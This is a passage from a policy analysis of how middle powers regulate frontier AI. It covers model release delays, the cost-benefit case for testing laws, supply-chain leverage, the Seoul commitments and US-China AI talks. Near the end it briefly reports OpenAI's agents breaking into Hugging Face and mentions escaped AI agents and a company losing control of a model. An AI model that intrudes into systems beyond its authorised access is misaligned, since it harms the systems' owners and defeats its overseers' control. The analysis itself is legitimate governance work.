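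The regulation was mostly data protection law, especially its limits on training models with personal data. It hindered models that handle images, audio or live video more than text-only models. Meta is the best-known example. CEPA reports that it paused its plans after Ireland's data protection regulator objected, then kept a multimodal version of its Llama model out of Europe. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK, the highest rates of the four companies, so the averages partly reflect Meta's choices.

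The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had delayed a model. Figueiredo (2026), reporting for MLex, stresses this finding and the researchers' warning that enforcement could change it. The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the study, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

Most of the delays also did little to keep Europeans from the best models. The study identified the leading model at each point using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which ranks models by overall ability. Britain never had to wait for the leading model, and the EU waited only once, for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. That model took 71 days to reach the web app in the EU, but European developers could build applications on it as soon as American developers could.

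Delays became rarer over time. In the first five months of 2026, every model the four companies released to the general public in the United States also came out in the EU and UK without delay. By then, companies had built larger legal departments and had more reason to sell widely, and regulators had explained more clearly how data protection law applies to language models.

The study has several limitations beyond its timing. Companies may publicly blame regulation for delays caused more by their own lack of readiness, and researchers who rely on public sources can't always tell. The percentages weight minor and major models equally and combine short delays with permanent refusals. The sample leaves out xAI, Mistral and every Chinese developer. Britain had no frontier safety law in those eight years, so its 7% isn't evidence of what such a law would do.

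Smith cites the figure as evidence that regulatory friction is already slowing British access, in an argument against the AI clause in the cybersecurity bill. The friction was real, but it came mainly from privacy rules that Britain has had for years. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, concludes more modestly that policymakers should consider possible delays when they design AI rules (Markeviciute 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*). GovAI also suggests that American national security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

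### When a testing law is worth the risk

Britain's business secretary rejected a testing law in December 2026 partly because it might cost the country its access to frontier models. Passing a law was "not as easy" as people thought, Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying. His argument can be written as a simple condition. A country acting alone gains from a testing law if:

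B > p × C

B is the safety benefit of the law, p is the probability that the law makes the country lose access, and C is the harm from losing that access.

The estimated probability that a testing law would make a country lose access to new AI models should include only the risk the law adds, because a country can lose access without one. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to keep the models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A senior US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. Britain faced that risk without a testing law, so ministers cannot attribute that risk to passing one.

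Suppose that losing frontier models for a year would cost a country £20 billion. A light law would require developers to continue the tests they already allow. It might bring £1 billion a year in safety benefits and carry a 2% risk of losing access. A strict law would let officials hold back a release for three months. It might bring £3 billion in benefits and carry a 25% risk. The figures are invented, but they show how the condition works:

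Light law: £1 billion > 0.02 × £20 billion = £0.4 billion

Strict law: £3 billion < 0.25 × £20 billion = £5 billion

The country should pass the light law and reject the strict one. The light law would remain worthwhile up to a risk of 5%, and the strict law up to 15%.

Light laws may carry less risk. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), an analysis of British AI regulation, warns that companies may leave the UK if they are required to do things they do not already do. It recommends basing British rules on the commitments developers made at international summits and on the EU's requirements for the most powerful systems. A company that already meets those standards would save little by leaving.

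The result also depends on how long the country would go without the models. If a developer responded to the strict law with a 71-day delay, like the one for Claude 3 Opus, the cost would fall from £20 billion to about £3.9 billion. Even at a 25% risk, the expected loss would be about £1 billion, and the strict law would pass the cost-benefit test. A minister who says that Britain might "lose access" therefore needs to say for how long.

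The benefit is the hardest number to estimate. If a law reduced the yearly chance of a £500 billion disaster by half a percentage point, it would be worth £2.5 billion a year, but nobody can measure such a small change in the chance of something that has never happened. Ministers who are sure the benefit is too small and campaigners who are sure it is large are therefore both guessing.

Acting together mainly changes the probability of losing access. Imagine that the strict law costs a developer £400 million a year in staff and delays, and that the developer makes £250 million a year in profit in the country. It would save money by leaving. If four other countries with markets of the same size adopted the same test and accepted each other's results, the developer would still pay about £400 million, but it would have £1.25 billion in profit to lose. It would probably stay. If the probability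 of losing access fell from 25% to 5%, the strict law would pass:

£3 billion > 0.05 × £20 billion = £1 billion

This works only if the countries agree on one test, since five different tests could cost the developer nearly five times as much. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares frontier AI rules in American states with international ones, finds that the rules are becoming broadly similar but that governments still disagree about key definitions and scope. Such details have been serious obstacles to legislation in the past.

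A joint law also protects the countries less from the US government than from a developer. In June 2026 the United States cut off every foreign country at once. The US government might hesitate to punish five allies for a shared testing law, because American companies would lose more sales, but it might also see the law as a coordinated attack on those companies.

### Whether safety rules discourage investment

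Companies and governments often say that regulation reduces investment in AI, but there is little evidence about the effect of safety rules. IT Pro's *UK firms are pulling ahead of EU competitors in the AI race* describes a 2025 survey for Dataiku, a company that sells AI software. Four in ten chief executives in France and a third in Germany said they had cancelled an AI project because of regulatory uncertainty, compared with one in five in the UK. Dataiku's chief executive concluded that less uncertainty was helping British companies act faster.

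The difference is large enough to take seriously. But the executives were explaining their own decisions, and a cancelled project may have had other problems. The survey also asked about uncertainty, not strictness, and a strict but clear law might lead to fewer cancellations than a mild but unclear one. GovAI's comparison supports this, since Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, yet the EU had more delays. The researchers attributed the delays to tougher enforcement in the EU and to the EU being slower to explain how the law applied.

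Developers often complain about the number of rules. Matt Brittin, Google's president for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, blamed more than 100 pieces of EU digital legislation since 2019, and above all their complexity. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* points out that companies like Google have money at stake, since they want to sell to the EU's 448 million people and avoid fines that can reach 7% of global turnover under the AI Act. Brittin may still be right about complexity, but that would be a reason to simplify the rules as a whole. Dropping the safety tests for a few frontier models would hardly make the rules less complex.

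Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* argues that independent oversight is essential for AI adoption because the public has little trust in companies or government. It also reports that public bodies repeatedly question whether newer frontier models are legal and ethical to use. These points make it plausible that good rules would help adoption, but they don't show that rules have done so.

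Comparing the seven countries does not settle the matter either. France announced €109 billion of planned AI investment in February 2025, when the AI Act was already law, while Japan's gap in private investment widened in the year it passed an Act without penalties. If binding rules drove investors away, one would expect the reverse. But planned investment is not the same as money spent, France has plenty of nuclear power for data centres, and data centre owners have few duties under the AI Act. It would be better to compare the same companies' decisions before and after August 2026, when the Commission gained its powers over frontier developers.

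### How security fears changed the argument

In 2026, fear of other countries' AI also became an argument for stricter rules. According to the Brussels think tank CEPS (2026), the success rate of AI agents on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks from Stanford University, rose from 5% to 96% in about two years, even excluding Mythos. When a model can break into a power company's computers, a government that cares about national strength has reason to find out what the model can do before criminals or rival states get it.

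The United States changed its position first. The Trump administration had opposed AI oversight and backed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, the White House considered requiring evaluations before release, according to the newsletter AI Central, but the order that followed in June made them voluntary. This shift made it harder for ministers in middle powers to argue that testing would leave their country behind the United States, because American officials were testing models themselves.

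Japan shows the change most clearly. After Mythos appeared, the government promised to review its Act, and by November it was drafting penalties with cyberattacks in mind. This meets the test used for race framing, because the provision changed, officials gave security as the reason, and the timing fits. Some companies' refusal to answer the government's questions could also partly explain the change, but it does not explain the focus on highly capable models. The evidence that security fears strengthened Japan's rules is therefore about as good as the evidence that race framing weakened them.

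Britain moved in the same direction, but not as far. In early September, its ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). In October, Narayan told Parliament that the country "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks. A week later, the government introduced its AI clause but still refused a general testing law.

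South Korea and Canada fit the pattern less well. Korean lawmakers have proposed letting the state designate dangerous models, but the science ministry had not ended its grace period by early December. In Canada, a shooting did more than cyberattacks to revive interest in regulation.

Security arguments don't always lead to safety rules. The American order of June 2026 kept foreigners away from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but it did not require Anthropic to make either model safer for Americans. Such restrictions may also not be effective for long. CEPS warns that a developer's restraint helps only until open models catch up, after which people can run similar systems without safeguards.

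Governments that see AI as a security matter may also share less information with each other. Telecompaper reported that the British government, alongside its AI clause, promised to limit international information sharing under the cybersecurity bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Of the other six countries, only France and Canada are included.

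## Whether middle powers can shape global safety norms

A safety norm is a shared expectation about how responsible developers or governments behave, such as testing a powerful model before release. Norms can spread without laws. No British statute requires such testing, but OpenAI and Google let Britain's AI Security Institute test their models, and in June 2026 the United States ordered its own voluntary testing scheme. Since 2023, middle powers have been good at starting norms like this one but much worse at holding developers and governments to them once they become expensive to follow.

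### Four kinds of influence

Middle powers can affect safety norms in four main ways:

- setting terms and standards, as the EU did with its code of practice and Japan with the Hiroshima AI Process;
- producing evidence, as Britain's institute does when it tests a model;
- controlling access to something the leading countries want, such as customers or memory chips;
- mediating between the United States and China.

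Middle powers can easily write standards, but developers can ignore them unless a government enforces them. To gather evidence about models, middle powers need access to them. They can threaten to cut off supplies without relying on anyone's goodwill, but the threat fails if the other side doubts that they would accept the losses. They can also mediate, but this is useful only while both sides want to talk.

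Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals offering about $10 million, argues that middle powers can shape global safety norms. It lists three contributions they have already made to safety: the EU AI Act, Britain's safety institute model, and the Singapore Consensus on research priorities. Only the AI Act included the power to bar a developer from a market.

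### From Bletchley to Delhi

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) predicted that the meeting would produce no international rules but could be an important first step. That was about right. The summit led to a scientific report, the first safety institutes and a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, where companies made more specific promises.

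The AI summits then moved away from frontier risk, starting in February 2025, when France shifted the Paris summit towards investment. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* concluded that the summits might no longer play the role their founders had imagined, and that a narrower approach to security risks could be more practical.

India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and focused on access to AI, development and practical uses. More than 80 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration, including the United States, China and Britain. Leading developers promised to share data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. Such tests would help a nurse who asks a chatbot about a drug dose in Telugu, but they wouldn't show whether the model can help someone make a weapon. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation,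 told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and Delhi, partly because the later text committed them to less. Widening the group made sense because people in India or Kenya will live with these systems too and had little say at Bletchley. But the summits did more in their first seven months than afterwards to set terms for frontier developers.

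### What companies promised at Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four more joined later. They included OpenAI, Google, Meta, the UAE's G42, France's Mistral, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework had to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below it. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that point.

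The companies only partly kept their promise to publish safety policies. METR's comparison of published policies covers twelve companies, or 60% of the signatories. xAI published a draft in time for the Paris summit, missed its own deadline for the final version, and released it in August 2025. Google had a framework but released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published a safety document for the model. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, which it denied.

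It is much harder to tell whether companies have kept the promise not to release a dangerous model, because each chose its own limit. Suppose two companies' models each complete 40% of the steps in a test of cyberattack skills. A company that set its limit at 30% would have to add safeguards or hold its model back, while one that set its limit at 50% could release its model and truthfully say it had kept the promise.

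Anthropic and OpenAI had already written safety frameworks in 2023, but the Seoul summit created an expectation that developers in Abu Dhabi and Seoul would have them too. The summit mattered more for what governments did afterwards. The EU and South Korea later turned parts of the practice into legal duties. The voluntary promise gave legislators a tested model to copy and made it awkward for companies to call the same duty impossible.

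### The scientific report and the network of institutes

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About a hundred experts work on it, with advisers from some 30 countries, including China. The report summarises what researchers know about the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI and makes no policy recommendations.

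The report makes no recommendations, which helps people from rival countries work on it together. Ministers have used it. Peter Kyle cited one of its warnings when he renamed Britain's institute in 2025, though that doesn't show the report changed the decision. An annual report also can't easily cover models that appear every few weeks, although the editors added two shorter updates in late 2025. The United States reportedly declined to back the second edition.

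Britain's institute has had the clearest influence through evidence. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and writing testing tools that safety organisations abroad now use. They count similar bodies in ten other countries, several of which had British help.

The institutes formed an international network in November 2024. Its members have run joint tests, including one that checked how well two models' safeguards worked in ten languages. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes the network as a useful platform for sharing information, but not one designed for political action. China isn't a member, so the two leading AI countries can't easily meet through the network.

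The institutes' influence also depends on developers giving them access to models. Anthropic reportedly withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from Britain's institute. *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) calls the earlier arrangement a system of patronage that relied on the good grace of American companies and, officials suspected, of the US government. Institutes can test open-weight models without the developer's cooperation, and the network could divide this work among its members so that ten small teams don't all test the same Chinese model and leave the next one untested.

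### Chips, sites, customers and people

Middle powers also supply things that the leading AI countries need. Liu argues that this can give a country far more leverage than its diplomatic weight would suggest. The table includes the Netherlands and Germany because they hold important parts of the supply chain.

| Source of leverage | Who has it | Possible use | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | South Korea | Restrict exports | Lost sales, American retaliation, and business for rival suppliers |
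| Chipmaking equipment and materials | The Netherlands, Japan, Germany | Refuse machines, parts or repairs | Lost sales, and buyers that learn to make their own |
| Data-centre sites | The UAE, France | Make permits or power conditional on inspections | Investors build elsewhere |
| Customers | The EU, and to a lesser extent Japan and Britain | Bar models that fail a test | Late access to models, or none |
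| Talent | Britain, Canada, France | Hire researchers for public testing | High salaries, and staff who leave for companies |

If South Korea stopped exporting memory chips, American data centres would keep running on the chips they already had. Imagine that American companies own 100 units of computing power, add 8 a month and have enough memory in stock for two months. After six months they would have 116 units instead of 148:

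100 + (2 × 8) = 116

100 + (6 × 8) = 148

They would have about a fifth less than planned, but still more than when the embargo began. So an embargo could slow the next generation of models, but it couldn't stop a model that a company had already trained. South Korea would lose sales in one of its largest industries, and Micron, an American rival to the two Korean makers, would be willing to take the orders. The embargo would also strain South Korea's relations with the United States, which helps defend it.

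Middle powers have stronger leverage in chipmaking equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. The Netherlands has kept those machines from China since 2019, but under American pressure, which suggests that the United States has had more control over this leverage than the Netherlands. Brookings notes that American export rules also cover some foreign equipment made with American technology. Middle powers have leverage over China as well. Liu reports that Germany and South Korea purified about 69% of the silicon for China, even though China is the largest source of raw silicon.

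A country that uses its control over a key supply as leverage can lose that leverage. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, and South Korea responded by building up its own suppliers, which made it less dependent on Japan.

A country that hosts data centres has more bargaining power after they are built, because investors can choose another country before construction but can't move the buildings afterwards. Even then, a developer can copy its models to another site and delete them from the first. The UAE has used its sites and money to bargain for American chips rather than safety tests.

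Governments can hire talented people, as Britain's institute has done, but they can't withhold them like machines, because people can emigrate. Talent is therefore more useful for producing evidence than for making threats.

### Carnegie's four scenarios

How much these positions are worth depends on how the technology develops. In Carnegie's October 2026 analysis, Winter-Levy derives four scenarios from two variables. The first is how fast frontier AI improves, and the second is the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. The scenarios are called Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

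In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap between the leading developers and the rest is large. One company or a small group builds systems that others can't copy, and the United States has the means and motive to ration them. The June restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were an early sign of this. A country that supplies an essential part could make Washington reluctant to cut it off, but one with nothing the Americans need would have little protection. If the gap stayed small, a country that lost access to an American model would lose much less, because it could switch to an open one.

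Winter-Levy concludes that supply-chain chokepoints are valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable in the most dangerous ones. This conclusion is more useful to the Netherlands and South Korea than to Canada, which can't create an equivalent of ASML by policy alone. Carnegie answers that a government can still gather information, keep its options open and start early. Taiwan began investing in semiconductors in the early 1980s, long before anyone could know how valuable they would become.

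A second difficulty for safety is that a country that uses its leverage to secure access to frontier models has less left to ask for tests or incident reports. It can get both only if the bargain includes both, for example a promise of continued access along with the kind of early warning of serious jailbreaks that Anthropic has promised the US government.

### Adoption first

Leicht and Ball argue for adoption on the grounds that middle powers can succeed at it. In a separate criticism of safety advocates, Leicht goes further and argues that trying to influence frontier development from abroad doesn't work and does harm.

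Leicht thinks foreign regulation worked best when few politicians were paying attention and officials could settle the details quietly, as with Europe's data protection law. That time has passed, and an American developer could now ask its own government for help if an EU rule became a real burden. Leicht is equally doubtful about a campaign for AI "red lines" at the UN, because the UN has no real power over a major state that refuses. The attempts also do harm at home and abroad, because American opponents can dismiss safety as a European import and voters in middle powers see advocates using national influence for a global cause.

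Leicht thinks middle powers should prepare their own countries for misuse, job losses and conflict. Rich countries with weak defences may well be the easiest targets for criminals, and a government that can't tax an American developer has fewer ways to help workers replaced by AI.

This advice can't prevent dangers that arise before anyone adopts a model. If a company loses control of an unreleased model, a well-prepared hospital in Lyon will cope better than a careless one, but neither could have prevented the accident. The EU has also started enforcing its rules for frontier developers, which Leicht's argument gave little reason to expect. Leicht could reply that requests for documents take little effort to answer, and that the prediction concerned enforcement with serious consequences for developers. The AI Office hasn't yet tried enforcement of that kind.

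Leicht's argument about priorities is persuasive for a country with little influence over developers, but less so as a reason for the EU to give up powers it already has. Leicht also leaves open the possibility that a group of middle powers could one day affect frontier development if it first became strong by pursuing its own interests.

### The case for working together

Brookings and Chatham House both want middle powers to cooperate, though for different purposes. Brookings focuses mainly on industry, proposing that Europe, Japan and South Korea share the expensive parts of AI, such as large training runs, and commit their public bodies to buying from one another. It opposes their using chip supplies as a weapon, because that would provoke the confrontation they are trying to avoid.

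Public purchasing could also spread safety norms. If hospitals and railways in all three places bought only from AI suppliers that reported serious incidents within 15 days, suppliers would have a commercial reason to report them that quickly everywhere. Because the rule would take effect through contracts, no legislature would have to regulate an American company directly.

Washington might still object to a coalition, and Brookings expects that it could respond by tightening chip licences, adding conditions to cloud contracts or applying pressure through security alliances. There is already a hint of this in Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains with 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. In August, Reuters reported on a draft letter in which the State Department would tell governments that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives"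 whose expectations conflicted with American ones. The obvious target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation with 29 founding members, but the wording could also cover a group of American allies. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

Funding is a bigger problem for Brookings' plan. Brookings estimates the cost at several hundred billion dollars and admits that the likely European and national funds come to tens of billions. European governments also compete over where to put the data centres. Brookings proposes starting with a few regulated industries, which is sensible but leaves most of the funding gap unfilled.

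In its June comment on cyber threats, Chatham House proposes a cheaper version, in which middle powers would strengthen the network of institutes for emergencies, share information with companies and negotiate as a bloc. A common incident form or a joint emergency team costs millions, not billions. The bloc would also have something to offer the companies, which want trust from foreign customers and a stable world to sell to. But Chatham House itself finds that international institutions lack enforcement power and that their members disagree radically about how important AI will be.

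Its longer paper, Chatham House (2026), accepts that agreement is close to impossible under present conditions and recommends preparing for a crisis that changes them. A crisis has led to agreement before. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. The plan is uncomfortable because it relies on an accident large enough to frighten governments but small enough to recover from. But the preparation is useful even without an agreement, because the same contacts and procedures would help during an ordinary cyberattack.

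### An agreement against superintelligence

Some campaigners want middle powers to go much further. In a paper, Conjecture, an AI company, and ControlAI, an advocacy group, propose that middle powers form a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. Leicht, who is sharply critical of the plan, writes that the coalition would have to be ready to threaten the critical digital infrastructure of the United States, an ally of most coalition members. Leicht nonetheless calls the paper "admirably honest" about what it would take to stop American development from outside.

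Leicht objects that each member would gain by leaving. Suppose ten countries agree to restrict supplies and the United States offers one of them chips, lower tariffs and secure access to models if it withdraws. The defector gets all of that and still shares the benefit if the other nine succeed. Once one country accepts, the coalition is weaker and the remaining members have more reason to ask for the same offer. A threat of sabotage adds the risk that a safety policy starts a serious conflict.

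Supporters can answer that this calculation treats superintelligence like an ordinary trade dispute. A government that believed the technology had a one in ten chance of killing its population would accept large economic losses to prevent that, and a special offer from Washington would be worth little if everyone died. This reasoning holds for a government that believes the premise, but none of the seven has acted as though it does, and Britain has refused to back even a domestic bill on the subject.

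Without threatening anyone, a coalition could develop ways to check that data centres aren't running a forbidden training job, and draft an agreement for the United States and China to use if they ever wanted a limit. Neither would stop a determined developer, but both would take years to prepare and would be hard to improvise in an emergency.

### Britain's G20 presidency

The best diplomatic opening for a middle power is probably the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and most of the seven countries or their regional bloc. Andy Burnham wants Britain's 2027 presidency to produce a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety based on his four principles. The Prime Minister's Office said the AI Security Institute would publish proposed international standards before the group's next meeting in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries.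 Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham is presenting Britain as an honest broker.

Researchers have found some grounds for hope in the G20's past. Turobov (2025) studied 71 of its official documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no language of races or rivalry in its texts on AI governance. But diplomats usually remove such language before publication, so its absence is better evidence of what members will sign than of how they behave.

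The more recent record is discouraging for Britain. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* reports that G20 ministers, meeting under the American presidency, unanimously supported the Carolina Principles, part of an American push against new AI regulators. China signed too, which TechRepublic considers tactical because both leading countries benefit when others place few limits on American and Chinese companies. Britain could still propose common tests and incident reports for existing institutes to handle, which would not require any country to create a regulator.

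Consensus in the G20 is also fragile. The United States stayed away from the 2025 summit in Johannesburg, where the other members adopted a declaration anyway. SAIIA's *The UK Should Be the G20’s Bridge Builder* interprets this as a sign of both growing confidence in the Global South and weak agreement within the group. A declaration on development can be worth having without the United States, but one on frontier AI would leave out most of the developers, which is why Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board.

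Britain's position at home makes the job harder. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that ministers want international agreement before they introduce their own AI law, and Breese describes a government that wants to lead the world but is struggling to decide how far its own rules should go. Other governments could reasonably ask why they should require incident reports that Britain does not. Britain could answer them by passing a short law on reporting, which could take effect even without G20 agreement.

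Middle powers could still make progress during the year even if Washington refuses. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them. A common test accepted by Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and the EU would achieve less than a global compact but is much more likely. The Commons committee that called for a British law has also asked for evidence on how to secure a global convention in 2027.

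### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, which organises discussions on international affairs, published ten principles for AI. They came out of a meeting that King Charles held in September at Dumfries House in Scotland, with guests including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. People from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also contributed, according to the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026).

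*King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under the principles, AI should serve people and the environment, humans should stay accountable where the stakes are highest, and nobody should hold unaccountable power over the technology. The principles also describe caution at the frontier as common sense and call for systems that are safe, honest and transparent by design. Ditchley does not intend them as a system of regulation.

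The principles for human-centred AI ask for less than the companies promised in Seoul two and a half years earlier. The Seoul commitments set a deadline, so outsiders could tell if a company missed it, and a condition under which a company would hold back a model. The new principles call for "prudence at the frontier", and a journalist could hardly prove that a developer had failed to show it. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) quotes the King as calling the issue "even more acute" than in September, yet the principles contain no duty that would become stricter as the danger grew.

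The meeting may have mattered more than the text. Few hosts could bring the heads of rival companies together in private, and Britain will need those contacts for the G20. Burnham could ask the same companies to add dates and measurable limits.

### When the United States and China talk directly

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have meanwhile begun talking without an intermediary. Their official dialogue on AI safety had been on hold since 2024, and they agreed to restart it at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. In September, China's commerce ministry confirmed that they had held a first AI dialogue as part of their trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

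Later that month, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The American text calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that President Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. On 11 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

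Much could go wrong with the US-China talks on AI. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe deep mistrust and American accusations of AI theft. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports former officials' view that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses. The Americans therefore have a reason to keep attending, but the Chinese have a reason to reveal little. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to get used to talking before an emergency, because a telephone line is of limited use to people who have never spoken to each other.

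This is good for safety but makes middle powers less important. Neither government needed Singapore or Britain to arrange the talks, and the two could settle on terms that suit only themselves. For example, they might agree to warn each other about an escaped AI agent without agreeing to warn Japan, even if the agent was running on Japanese computers.

Technical help is the most useful thing middle powers can offer here. An incident channel needs a definition of an incident. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, a Chinese official might have wanted a warning within hours, while an American one might have considered it a private company's problem. The institutes could propose a severity scale and a standard form, and ask for copies of any report that affects their countries. Chatham House also suggests Switzerland, Singapore and Britain as hosts for emergency backchannels in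 case the official talks stall. Any of the three could start one without waiting for the G20 by keeping a few officials in regular contact with both capitals.
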